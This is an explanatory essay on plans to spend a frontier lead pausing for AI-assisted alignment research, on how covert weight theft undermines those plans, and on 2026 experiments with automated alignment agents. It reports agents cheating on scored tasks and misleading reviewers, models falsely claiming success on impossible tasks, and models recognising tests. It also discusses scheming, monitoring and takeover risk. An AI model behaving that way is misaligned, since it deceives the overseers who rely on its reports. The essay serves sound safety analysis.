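# Spending a lead on AI-assisted alignment research when a rival may hold the same model

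## Which plans spend a lead on AI-assisted alignment research?

Spending a lead on alignment research means that the developer of the world's most capable AI model stops raising its models' general abilities for some months, puts its existing models to work on making AI safe, and resumes before a competitor catches up. People who work on AI safety have published versions of this strategy since at least 2022, mostly as a fallback in case governments fail to stop or slow the race between developers. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) divides the field's plans into those that aim for a global pause, ideally lasting decades, and those that take the race as given and set out how the more careful companies should use whatever months they are ahead. By his account, the fallback was the conventional wisdom until about 2023, when public alarm after ChatGPT made a global pause look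 more attainable.

### The terms

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training produces these numbers. A program feeds text and practice tasks through a network of simple calculations, measures how far the output falls short, and nudges each number in the direction that would have improved the output. It does this repeatedly on many thousands of specialised chips, which is slow and extremely expensive. Copying the weights is quick and cheap because they are just files. Anyone who has the files and enough chips can run the model, or train it further, without repeating the original training.

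Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. It is hard partly because good behaviour under observation proves little. Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) argues that a developer who penalises whatever bad behaviour it finds, and trusts the system once that behaviour stops, may train the system to wait and misbehave only when nobody can catch or stop it. Researchers call it scheming when a model covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to comply.

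The word "lead" covers two quantities, which can differ if a rival steals the leader's model. The head start is the time a rival would need to build a model as good as the leader's by its own work. The margin is the longest pause after which the leader still reaches the next dangerous level of capability before the rival does. If both sides advance at the same speed and the rival relies only on its own work, the two are equal, so a head start of six months allows a pause of just under six months. If the rival has a copy of the leader's model, the margin can shrink even though the head start stays the same. To "spend" or "burn" a lead is to use the head start as research time, so that most of it is gone when the pause ends.

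The plans use AI for the research because few people can do it and the plans allow only months. A hundred researchers working for half a year put in fifty researcher-years. If AI systems tripled what each researcher got done, the same half-year would yield the equivalent of 150, and a developer can run more copies of a model as long as it has the chips. Not every step speeds up this much, because experiments also need chips and people have to read the results and decide whether to believe them. Alexander adds a reason to do the work late. Just before superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, researchers can use very advanced systems. Findings about a weak model may not carry over to a strong one.

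The same skills make the period dangerous, because a model that can do alignment research can probably also do the research and engineering that produce better AI. This is called AI R&D automation. Better models then do that research faster, which produces still better models. Writers call this runaway process an intelligence explosion, and most of the plans place their pause at its beginning or early in it.

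### From Magma to Superalignment

Karnofsky's 2022 essay is the earliest of the plans and still one of the most detailed about the leader's dilemma. It uses a method he called nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions as if the decisive events were going to happen very soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. The leader is a fictional company called Magma, a name he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The plan starts when Magma finds good reason to think that it can build transformative AI (roughly, AI able to automate most scientific and technical progress) within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to take special precautions before there is much chance of someone else deploying such a system.

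In Karnofsky's set-up, Magma may have this slack because it is well ahead in money, algorithms or talent, or because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is. Stealing a model can eliminate a technical advantage overnight, but it doesn't change how careful the thief is.

Magma faces what Karnofsky calls action risk and inaction risk. If it deploys very powerful systems, it may have trained them, without knowing it, towards aims that lead them to disempower people. If it declines to build them, someone less careful may do so, with results at least as bad. His answer is to build systems that are safe enough to use and then use them to bring both risks down. In the months available, Magma works on four things:

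- rewarding the behaviour it actually wants, and not behaviour that merely looks good to the judge;
- making sure that good behaviour holds up in situations unlike those in training;
- closing the security holes and human weaknesses through which a misaligned system could escape;
- testing, continually, whether any of this is working.

AI does part of the work at each step. For instance, Magma might judge a large piece of AI-written code by breaking it into small parts and having a second AI, trained to imitate human judgement, assess each part. Or it might have one system argue that another is being deceptive, and have a person or a third system decide between them. Karnofsky calls these arrangements checks and balances, and hopes AI systems could eventually take over much of the work of aligning their more powerful successors.

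Karnofsky's plan has no fixed end date. Magma uses its reasonably safe systems to patch vulnerabilities across the economy, help governments monitor one another, and improve alignment methods. The better methods let it build somewhat stronger systems that are still reasonably safe, and it may then repeat the cycle. He argues that a big enough success in alignment would effectively eliminate action risk, and would also reduce inaction risk because Magma could share its methods with competitors. He considered the danger serious but not inevitable, and said that how well AI can check AI was one of the things he was least sure about.

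OpenAI turned a related idea into a programme. It had already described this type of approach in a 2022 post, *Our approach to alignment research*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the field's most pessimistic researchers, responded in a post that their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up. They disagreed with the approach, which they characterised as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI, but praised OpenAI for having a plan and publishing it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same.

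Every plan here faces the objection that if people can't tell whether a model is trustworthy, they can't simply trust its research on trustworthiness. Defenders reply that people can check much of the research even when they can't vouch for the model, and that a model too weak to deceive its supervisors reliably may still be strong enough to help. The strength of this reply depends on how much alignment research people can check, and so far they have found some parts much easier to check than others.

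In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement. The team's first objective was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, which OpenAI could then run in very large numbers. To get one it could rely on, the team proposed to use AI to help evaluate other AI on tasks too hard for people to judge, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings. It also proposed to train some misaligned models on purpose to see whether the other methods caught them.

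Superalignment did not include a pause. It set aside a share of computing power while the rest of the company kept building stronger models, so it needed no lead and took effect when it was announced. It was planned to last four years, but OpenAI ended it after ten months, without a rival having to overtake the company first. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the company had never delivered the promised fifth of computing power.

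### Plans sorted by political will

The vocabulary people now use comes from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrusted AI safely. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) arranges the options by how much the people in charge are willing to give up, which determines how much time there is for safety work.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What happens |
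|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in strong cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety; a slow, controlled rise in capability |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort behind a lead that the government secures |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly rough handoff |
| D | A small team inside the company | No reserved lead, only limited computing power | The team gets what research it can out of the AI and prepares a plausibly safe handoff |
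| E | Almost nobody | None | The remaining job is to raise political will |

A handoff happens when people let AI systems run further AI development and safety work without checking most of it. Plans C and D end in a handoff, and the months before it are for making the AI that will do this work trustworthy. Greenblatt put the risk that AI takes over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one experienced researcher's guesses, not estimates from a data set, but they show how much he thinks time and willingness matter. Plan A allows about ten years, Plan B three at most, and Plan C only months, so the largest cut in time is between Plans A and B. He nevertheless concluded that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies the people who matter most.

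Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario by six authors from the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the 9 July announcement of *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) presented its Plan A as the least bad plan they knew. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario compares Plan A with four alternatives, B, C, D and S.

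Plan C is nicknamed "Burn the Lead". In the authors' scenario, the US government can see by 2030 that AI R&D is about to become fully automatic. It presses the leading company to pause for safety work, but the companies and China resist. The United States ends up spending its lead alone by pausing for a few months during the intelligence explosion, with no verified agreement and no sabotage of Chinese projects. The authors prefer this to Plan D, an outright race, but still think it is a bad plan, because a few months is probably too short, even perfectly aligned superintelligence would leave open whose wishes it serves, and the risk of a third world war seems too high.

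The alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040*, works out Plan C from the company's point of view. Its authors call it a rough draft. They assume that a responsible company is in the lead and that competitors, American or foreign, would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. They also assume that the company's leaders would make very large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months, but lean towards proceeding and will run a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chances of winning. The same plan would suit a US government that regulated companies as strictly as it could without losing to China. The authors write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the plan, because the plan assumes so few resources.

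The company passes through four phases. Preparation lasts until AI makes AI research labour about three times as productive. The company then treats scheming as a current risk, puts countermeasures in place, and learns to get good safety research from its models. It pauses when the models are capable enough, in principle, to take over both AI development and safety work. Whether that is the right level is a separate question. After the pause, the company hands this work over to the AI systems, which then manage their own succession.

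During the pause, the company has two technical jobs. It must prevent a catastrophe before the handoff, largely through controls that work even on models it does not trust, and it must make its AI more suitable to defer to. The second job means moving a model along a scale that runs from scheming, through doing tasks as intended, to a robust willingness to accept correction. It also means making the model better at safety work relative to its general ability, since a model can be excellent at programming but poor at conceptual research whose results are hard to verify. Part of the AI labour goes into gaining more time, through work such as building tools to verify an international agreement or producing demonstrations of danger that might persuade a government to act.

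In the roadmap, the pause uses most of the lead but not all of it, because the AI systems also need time to proceed carefully after the handoff. A company with a six-month lead might therefore pause for four or five months and leave the remaining weeks to those systems. Their next step depends partly on the alignment tax, which is the extra time, extra computing power or loss of performance that safety requires. If the tax is low, they can give the safety methods away and expect competitors to use them. If it is high, they have to stay ahead of everyone, obtain regulation that binds everyone, or stop the others by sabotage. The roadmap also discusses a company that stays paused, lets others overtake it, and hands its results to whoever is in front. According to the roadmap, this might turn out to be the right choice, but almost no chief executive would allow it.

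Alexander's Plan C is broader than either version. It includes most of the similar plans and lets several safety-minded companies pause together. For example, if two of them are both two months ahead of the nearest competitor that does not share their concern, they pause for those two months and release at the last moment. The companies must trust one another, and each must keep its model from the competitor, so the plan depends on the security of the least secure company.

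Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), a Hungarian article on the scenario, recounts an informal poll by Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project. He asked about a hundred people at a talk, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answer was that the company would be about three months ahead and would give up a third of that, or about one month. A show of hands is weak evidence, though many of the respondents were in a position to know. One month is the bottom of the range that the roadmap assumes for the whole lead.

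Vitalik Buterin (2026), the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a different criticism in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that Plan C amounts to racing in practice, because the good people must build dangerous AI as fast as possible to have room for good deeds later. This criticism has some force. A company needs a lead before it can spend one, so the plan gives it a reason to hurry until it stops. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that does not wait until the last moment. A company halts its largest training runs, and possibly its small-scale capability research, on terms it sets. It moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes if nobody else follows. The pause is partly a signal to other developers, and its length depends on their response as well as the company's lead.

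### What the companies say they will do

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher, the kind of system that Superalignment wanted. Such a system would do the alignment research in every plan above. It would also let its owner, or anyone with a copy, build the next model faster.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further towards a pause. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for a slowdown that would buy an extra year or two. The news agency ANI summarised his three steps that month: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others. Michael Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip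 3.0’* (2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by the evening of the essay's publication. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia had opposed a slowdown two days before the essay appeared, and neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the idea. *AI #197*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, describes a sequel in which Amodei set out five things that legislation should contain, along with steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

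A slowdown of this kind differs from Plan C in that the leader gains research time and keeps its head start, as long as all the developers slow down by the same amount. That makes it possible to talk about a year or two of research time, when Kokotajlo's audience expected a month. But every developer that matters has to take part, and a rival that has secretly copied the leader's model could keep working without openly defecting.

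*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a proposal by Fist, Khan and colleagues from the think tank Institute for Progress, would have the United States extend its lead over China to buy time for managing the risks. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm, and they offer the recommendations as preparation.

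### What hidden theft does to the plans

A Plan C pause works only if the leader knows how far ahead it is, its rivals do not have its model, the research produces results in time, and the leader can act on those results. Hidden theft, the copying of the weights without the leader's knowledge, undermines some of these four conditions more than others.

If the model leaks or is stolen, a developer's belief that its rivals are behind immediately becomes false. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, thinks this is likely enough to count against slowing down at the wrong moment. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes him as saying that if developers built very powerful AI and then delayed deploying it for safety, there is a good chance that the systems, or the techniques for building them, would leak or be stolen.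 He wants progress on frontier algorithms to stop until security and alignment are ready. In his view, security has to come before the kind of pause that Plan C describes.

Undetected theft also makes the leader's estimate of its own lead wrong. A company estimates its lead from what rivals release, how many chips they seem to have, and what its staff hear. A rival that uses a stolen model only internally need not change any of these. The leader may therefore still estimate a six-month lead and plan a five-month pause when its real lead is a few weeks. If it discovers the theft, it can at least change the schedule. The roadmap recommends slowing down earlier, perhaps to China's own pace, if security is poor and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms, since going faster would only give the competitor more advanced technology. But the leader can follow this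 advice only if it knows about the leaks.

A company that suspects a rival has its model may not act on that suspicion. Irving points out that conditional pause agreements between companies require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence. A few odd entries in an access log and a rival's model that seems a little too good would be ambiguous in the same way.

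Theft doesn't change the pace of the research, because the leader still has the same models, chips and people. It does change the deadline, which may already have been tight. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's baseline forecast now put the intelligence explosion in 2027, before the date OpenAI has set for its automated researcher. Mowshowitz thought that many people had moved their forecasts too far, and told his readers to be ready for 2029 to arrive with things looking mostly normal.

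A leader can act on the results by applying any better training method it finds to its own models, whether or not a copy exists elsewhere. The main threats to this step come from the leader's own situation and choices. *AI 2040* does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead or to slow down alone, and OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team without immediate pressure from a rival. But even a leader that does everything right changes only the models in its own data centres. The rival's copy still has whatever faults it had when it was stolen, and a less careful developer may already be training it further.

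## What can a few months of AI-assisted alignment research achieve?

A pause is only as valuable as the research the leader gets done during it. Until recently, people who proposed pauses had to guess how much research that would be. In 2026 several groups put AI agents (models that write code, run experiments and act on the results without a person directing each step) to work on research problems for days at a time. The agents beat people where a computer could score each attempt but did badly where experts had to judge the work, and much of the research that the plans call for can't be scored by a computer.

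### Research with a score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, and would then make mistakes that those systems could have avoided. To imitate this, the researchers had a small model teach a model eight times its size. A good training method lets the larger model learn the intended task without copying the smaller model's errors.

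The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score after learning from the weak teacher − weak teacher's score) ÷ (strong model's score after learning from correct answers − weak teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% on a task, and the strong model would score 80% if it learned from correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 65% has a PGR of 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

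Two researchers spent seven days tuning four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, about 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. Each copy had a workspace, a forum for sharing findings, and a server that returned the PGR of any method it submitted. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.), the technical account of the experiment, concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical.

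The methods did worse outside the original task. On problems new to the agents, their best method reached 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best reached 0.75 in maths but made the coding results worse. The researchers also tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training system, and found no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea and scored it simply, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models. But a leader would want to align models like Claude Sonnet 4, and the agents had tuned their method to two small models and one data set.

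The agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. Another, on a task that involved judging whether code was correct, ran the code against some tests and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, moved on to ten faults that developers already try to remove, including deception, sycophancy (flattering the user's opinions), power seeking, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards). For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not see the test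 questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that made the small model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

Each fault had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so an agent had to improve the model's score on every test to score above zero. For example, a method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

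For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. The gains held up on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in longer conversations in which an automated auditor called Petri tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote up 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the people could not. Each agent figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which makes it more likely to reflect luck. Chen and colleagues make both points.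 Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour against $150 for a researcher, so where a good test exists, a developer can buy a very large number of competent attempts to pass it.

When the first experiment came out, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the real question was when machines could propose their own research directions effectively. The study by Chen and colleagues partly answers this, as thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But the agents mostly chose well-known techniques. In 98% of their methods against sycophancy, they had the small model learn from its own non-flattering answers. Picking a known technique to raise a given score is much easier than deciding what to study when nobody has defined the score.

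Chen and colleagues also ran a trial that looks much more like a pause. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model slightly more capable than itself. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and raised the early version's score to 65% on an audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The winning set had only about 2,400 examples, whereas published training recipes use hundreds of thousands.

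That is a lot for two and a half days, and more encouraging than the earlier failure on Claude Sonnet 4. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and the agent was trying to raise the same audit score used to measure its success. Nobody checked whether the improvement would survive the extensive further training that commercial models go through. The agent also achieved less than Anthropic's ordinary process already had, whereas a leader would pause in the hope of finding what its ordinary process misses. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, a qualifier missing from the title of Anthropic's blog post on the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

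### Research that experts had to judge

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two research questions that had no score. Each was the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question, which bears on alignment, concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data differs too much from the data a model has learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 for running the model, more money for chips, and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

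They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, but gave them up after quick tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and then presented the failures as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

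Criticism from AI reviewers did not help the agents much. The agents sent their drafts to these reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. We still can't tell whether AI reviewers can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have rejected them too.

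Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failings, so the failings were not limited to one model. They plan to test newer models. The agents did not fake results, and they produced a few minor findings that interested the authors.

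### Why the scored results do not carry over

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for a defined experiment, have a clear standard of success. Fuzzy tasks have none, and experts may disagree about the answer. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, such as whether a photograph contains a bus, but they systematically misjudge others. The paper argues that alignment research contains many tasks that people systematically misjudge.

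The most important fuzzy task is deciding, at the end of the pause, whether the next model is safe enough to build or to take over the work. Researchers can't put that model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, studies of weaker models and readings of the model's internal workings. They then have to judge how much this evidence shows about the next model.

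They also have to combine the evidence from different tests. Suppose that a leader has five tests for scheming, and that each would miss a scheming model one time in five. If the tests fail independently, all five will miss it about one time in 3,000. But suppose that all five assume the model can't tell when it is being tested, and that this assumption has a one in ten chance of being false. If a scheming model that can tell would pass every test, the chance of missing it rises to about one in ten. A leader that treated the tests as independent would then underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300, even if each test were sound on its own. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to make this problem worse, because the agents share weights, training and data and so tend to make the same mistakes.

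This can happen even if the AI has no bad intentions. A developer that trains agents on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. Alignment research could also involve impossible tasks, since a leader would be asking its agents for methods that may not exist.

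A person therefore has to check the work, which takes time. Anthropic expects that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods. Reviewing each for half an hour would take one person about twenty working weeks. Nobody had to do this because the methods could be ranked by score, but fuzzy work would have no such ranking.

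Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, takes the arithmetic much further. If 10,000 agents each produce a thousand tokens (roughly, short words or pieces of words) per second, they produce about a trillion a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time get through about a hundred million words a day, or one ten-thousandth of that. People would therefore see the research almost entirely through summaries, which other AI systems would have to write. The comparison overstates the problem, because no head of a laboratory reads every line the staff write.

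The short 2025 post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* distinguishes two models of research progress, and the difference matters for planning. In the additive model, progress is human work plus AI work, so people contribute little once AI does most of it. In the multiplicative model, progress is the product of the two, because people can use only as much AI research as they can direct and judge. Doubling the number of agents then achieves little unless the people in charge also understand more. One reply to the post argues that supervising research will not stay the bottleneck for long, and that better methods of checking AI work are more useful to prepare. Either kind of preparation has to happen before the pause.

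Experiments take time too, and some cannot start until others finish. Half-hour training runs allow 1,440 successive attempts in 30 days. If a fault appears only after a model has worked on its own for three days, 30 days allow only ten attempts. More chips let a developer run many experiments side by side, but they do not shorten a sequence in which each result determines what to try next. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to cause this kind of delay, since those faults may show up only in long tasks and need many runs to observe reliably.

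Computing power was no obstacle in the scored experiments, and a leader that has stopped its largest training runs can use those chips for alignment, but it could still run short. Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who has written at length on automating alignment research, considers the possibility that pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model, tends to produce schemers. Researchers would then have to repeat that stage in different ways to see what helps, and the computing power needed would rise fast.

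A scheming agent would be worse than a careless one. It could hold back its best ideas, or plant a flaw in the training method meant for its successor. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most cases the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to mislead the reviewer about what it was doing. No cheat became a reported result. This is only partly reassuring, because the monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as most of the agents, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

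### Carlsmith's case for starting with experiments

Carlsmith accepts most of these difficulties and still thinks there is a real chance of safely automating alignment research. His target is an AI that safely does every part of the research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such an AI cannot be harder than aligning a superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence would meet the target. Anyone who believes people could eventually align a superintelligence on their own should therefore also believe they could build the research AI, which would then do the rest of the work faster.

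He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some of it aims to make a number go up, as in the experiments on weak-to-strong supervision and the ten faults. A larger part, which he calls empirical alignment research, resembles ordinary science. Researchers run experiments, argue over what the results mean, and settle the argument with further experiments. Conceptual research covers questions that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle, so people can only think and argue about them. It includes working out how an AI might endanger people and judging whether an overall safety plan is sound.

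People have evaluated science well but have done much worse with philosophy and forecasting, where disagreements persist for generations. Carlsmith would therefore automate empirical work first and use it to improve the tools for judging conceptual work. For instance, automated researchers could run many experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, to find out which rules lead judges to the truth on questions with known answers. The leader could then apply those rules to questions whose answers are unknown. Automated researchers could also study the internal workings of models. Carlsmith notes that people can evaluate either an output or the process that produced it, so understanding how an AI reaches its conclusions would help them decide how far to trust it when they cannot check those conclusions.

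The weak step is applying methods that work on questions with known answers to questions without them. A debate format that works for physics problems may fail when the question is whether a safety argument has overlooked something. Carlsmith says nobody knows how much such methods can achieve. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the existing ones will be enough, because breaking a problem into parts that people can check does not show how the uncertainties in those parts are correlated.

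Kirgis and colleagues' results also pose a problem for his argument. Both of their questions were empirical by his definition, but the agents still failed because they ran poor experiments and drew the wrong conclusions from them. His argument concerns AI that already matches the best human researchers, so these results don't refute it. But they do mean that in mid-2026 a leader could not yet take the first step he describes on work that doesn't come with a score.

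He describes three ways to do the research despite the risk of scheming. The first models capable of the research may not scheme at all, and he thinks it quite unlikely that current ones do. Researchers may learn to detect and prevent scheming. Or, as a temporary and dangerous measure, they may give models that might be scheming work whose results people can check thoroughly. All three work better for empirical research, because a scheming model can't mislead people as easily when others can repeat the experiment. He has no comparable answer to shortages of time, money and staff, and says that doing a huge amount of this research in the middle of an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous.

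### Guesses at what the effort buys

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of alignment research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Some people have guessed, and their guesses at least show what they disagree about.

Greenblatt, whose Plans A to E sort the options by political will, guesses that AI able to do week-long machine learning tasks on its own, but without interesting ideas, could speed up safety work 5 to 10 times if it were cheap and fast enough. His description fits the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study fairly well, except that theirs also misjudged which experiments to trust. The speed-up depends on how much of safety work consists of such tasks. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

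1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Even if the AI's share took no time, the AI would have to do 80% of the work to make research five times faster, and 90% to make it ten times faster. A critic of Greenblatt's guess made this objection and added that the share would have to be even higher, because people have to understand the details of an experiment to learn from it. If the AI did half the work ten times faster, research overall would be only about 1.8 times faster.

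Greenblatt also guesses that doing a huge amount of fairly ordinary machine learning research very well and at the right time would cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 50% to 5%, though he says the size of the effect is unclear. His critic thought a 90% reduction was too much to expect, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together and people would make mistakes implementing them.

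Two commentators on Karnofsky's Magma scenario, Eli and Charlotte, tried to estimate the effect of doubling the effort. They found it easier to imagine losing half of the people who work on AI risk, so they guessed how much that would reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Eli guessed a relative reduction of about 3% (range 0.5% to 10%), and Charlotte about 0.4% (0.1% to 2%). Eli had put Magma's initial chance at 25% and Charlotte at 56%, so the reductions come to about 0.75 and 0.2 percentage points.

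Eli and Charlotte are guessing about the effect of somewhat more or less of the present effort, while Greenblatt, whose guesses look far more optimistic, imagines an enormous, well-run effort with powerful AI available to experiment on. Eli thinks success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which no amount of staff can change. In Charlotte's model, if AI systems turn out misaligned by default, the chance of fixing the problem is 10% without useful AI assistants and 50 to 90% with them. So one can consistently believe that a working automated researcher would help a great deal even though a few extra researchers would help little. On that view, the value of a pause depends mostly on whether the leader has such a system when the pause begins.

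### Does automation help capability research more?

Lermen argues that it is easier to train AI for capabilities work than for safety work. Capabilities work has clear measures, such as whether code runs or a proof is correct, and developers can train AI directly on them. Safety has fewer measures, and a model can pass a safety test by recognising it and behaving well, whereas it cannot fake the solution to a hard maths problem. Lermen cites Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview, which found internal signs that the model recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, though it said so in only about 1%.

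Bowkis and colleagues agree about the feedback, and Chen and colleagues, who are generally more optimistic, also expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability for this reason. Carlsmith, however, points out that capability research also takes taste and interpretation, and that agents that flatter their supervisors or game their scores will slow it down too. Developers have strong commercial reasons to solve those problems, and the solutions should help alignment. Kirgis and colleagues' work partly supports him, since the agents did no better on the ordinary machine learning question than on the one about personas. But Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of frontier development depends on open questions of this kind and how much consists of raising known scores.

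No experiment has directly compared how much AI agents speed up capability research and alignment research. Most of the reasons suggest that capability research speeds up more, so Lermen is probably right about that, but nobody knows how much more. During a pause, the leader can avoid this problem by giving its agents only alignment work, but a rival that has copied the model can still use it for capability research. If the agents make capability research five times faster and alignment research twice as fast, then each month the rival makes five months of capability progress while the leader makes two months of alignment progress.

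### What a month could yield now

When Kokotajlo asked his audience how much of its lead a company would give up, the typical answer was one month. At the pace of the trial on Claude Opus 4.8, a company could run twelve 60-hour rounds in a row in that time, and many more in parallel. The leader could plausibly use them to reduce the misbehaviour it already knows how to measure, and do so faster than its staff could alone. Its agents could also build and run the experiments its researchers design, repeat important results, and write many new tests. If the agents did half of the researchers' work ten times as fast, the company would get a little under two months of research done in the month.

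A few months of AI-assisted research is much less likely to produce a new understanding of scheming or evidence strong enough to justify a handoff. The agents have not shown that they can reach a sound answer to an open question in a week, and people would have to check whatever the agents claimed to find.

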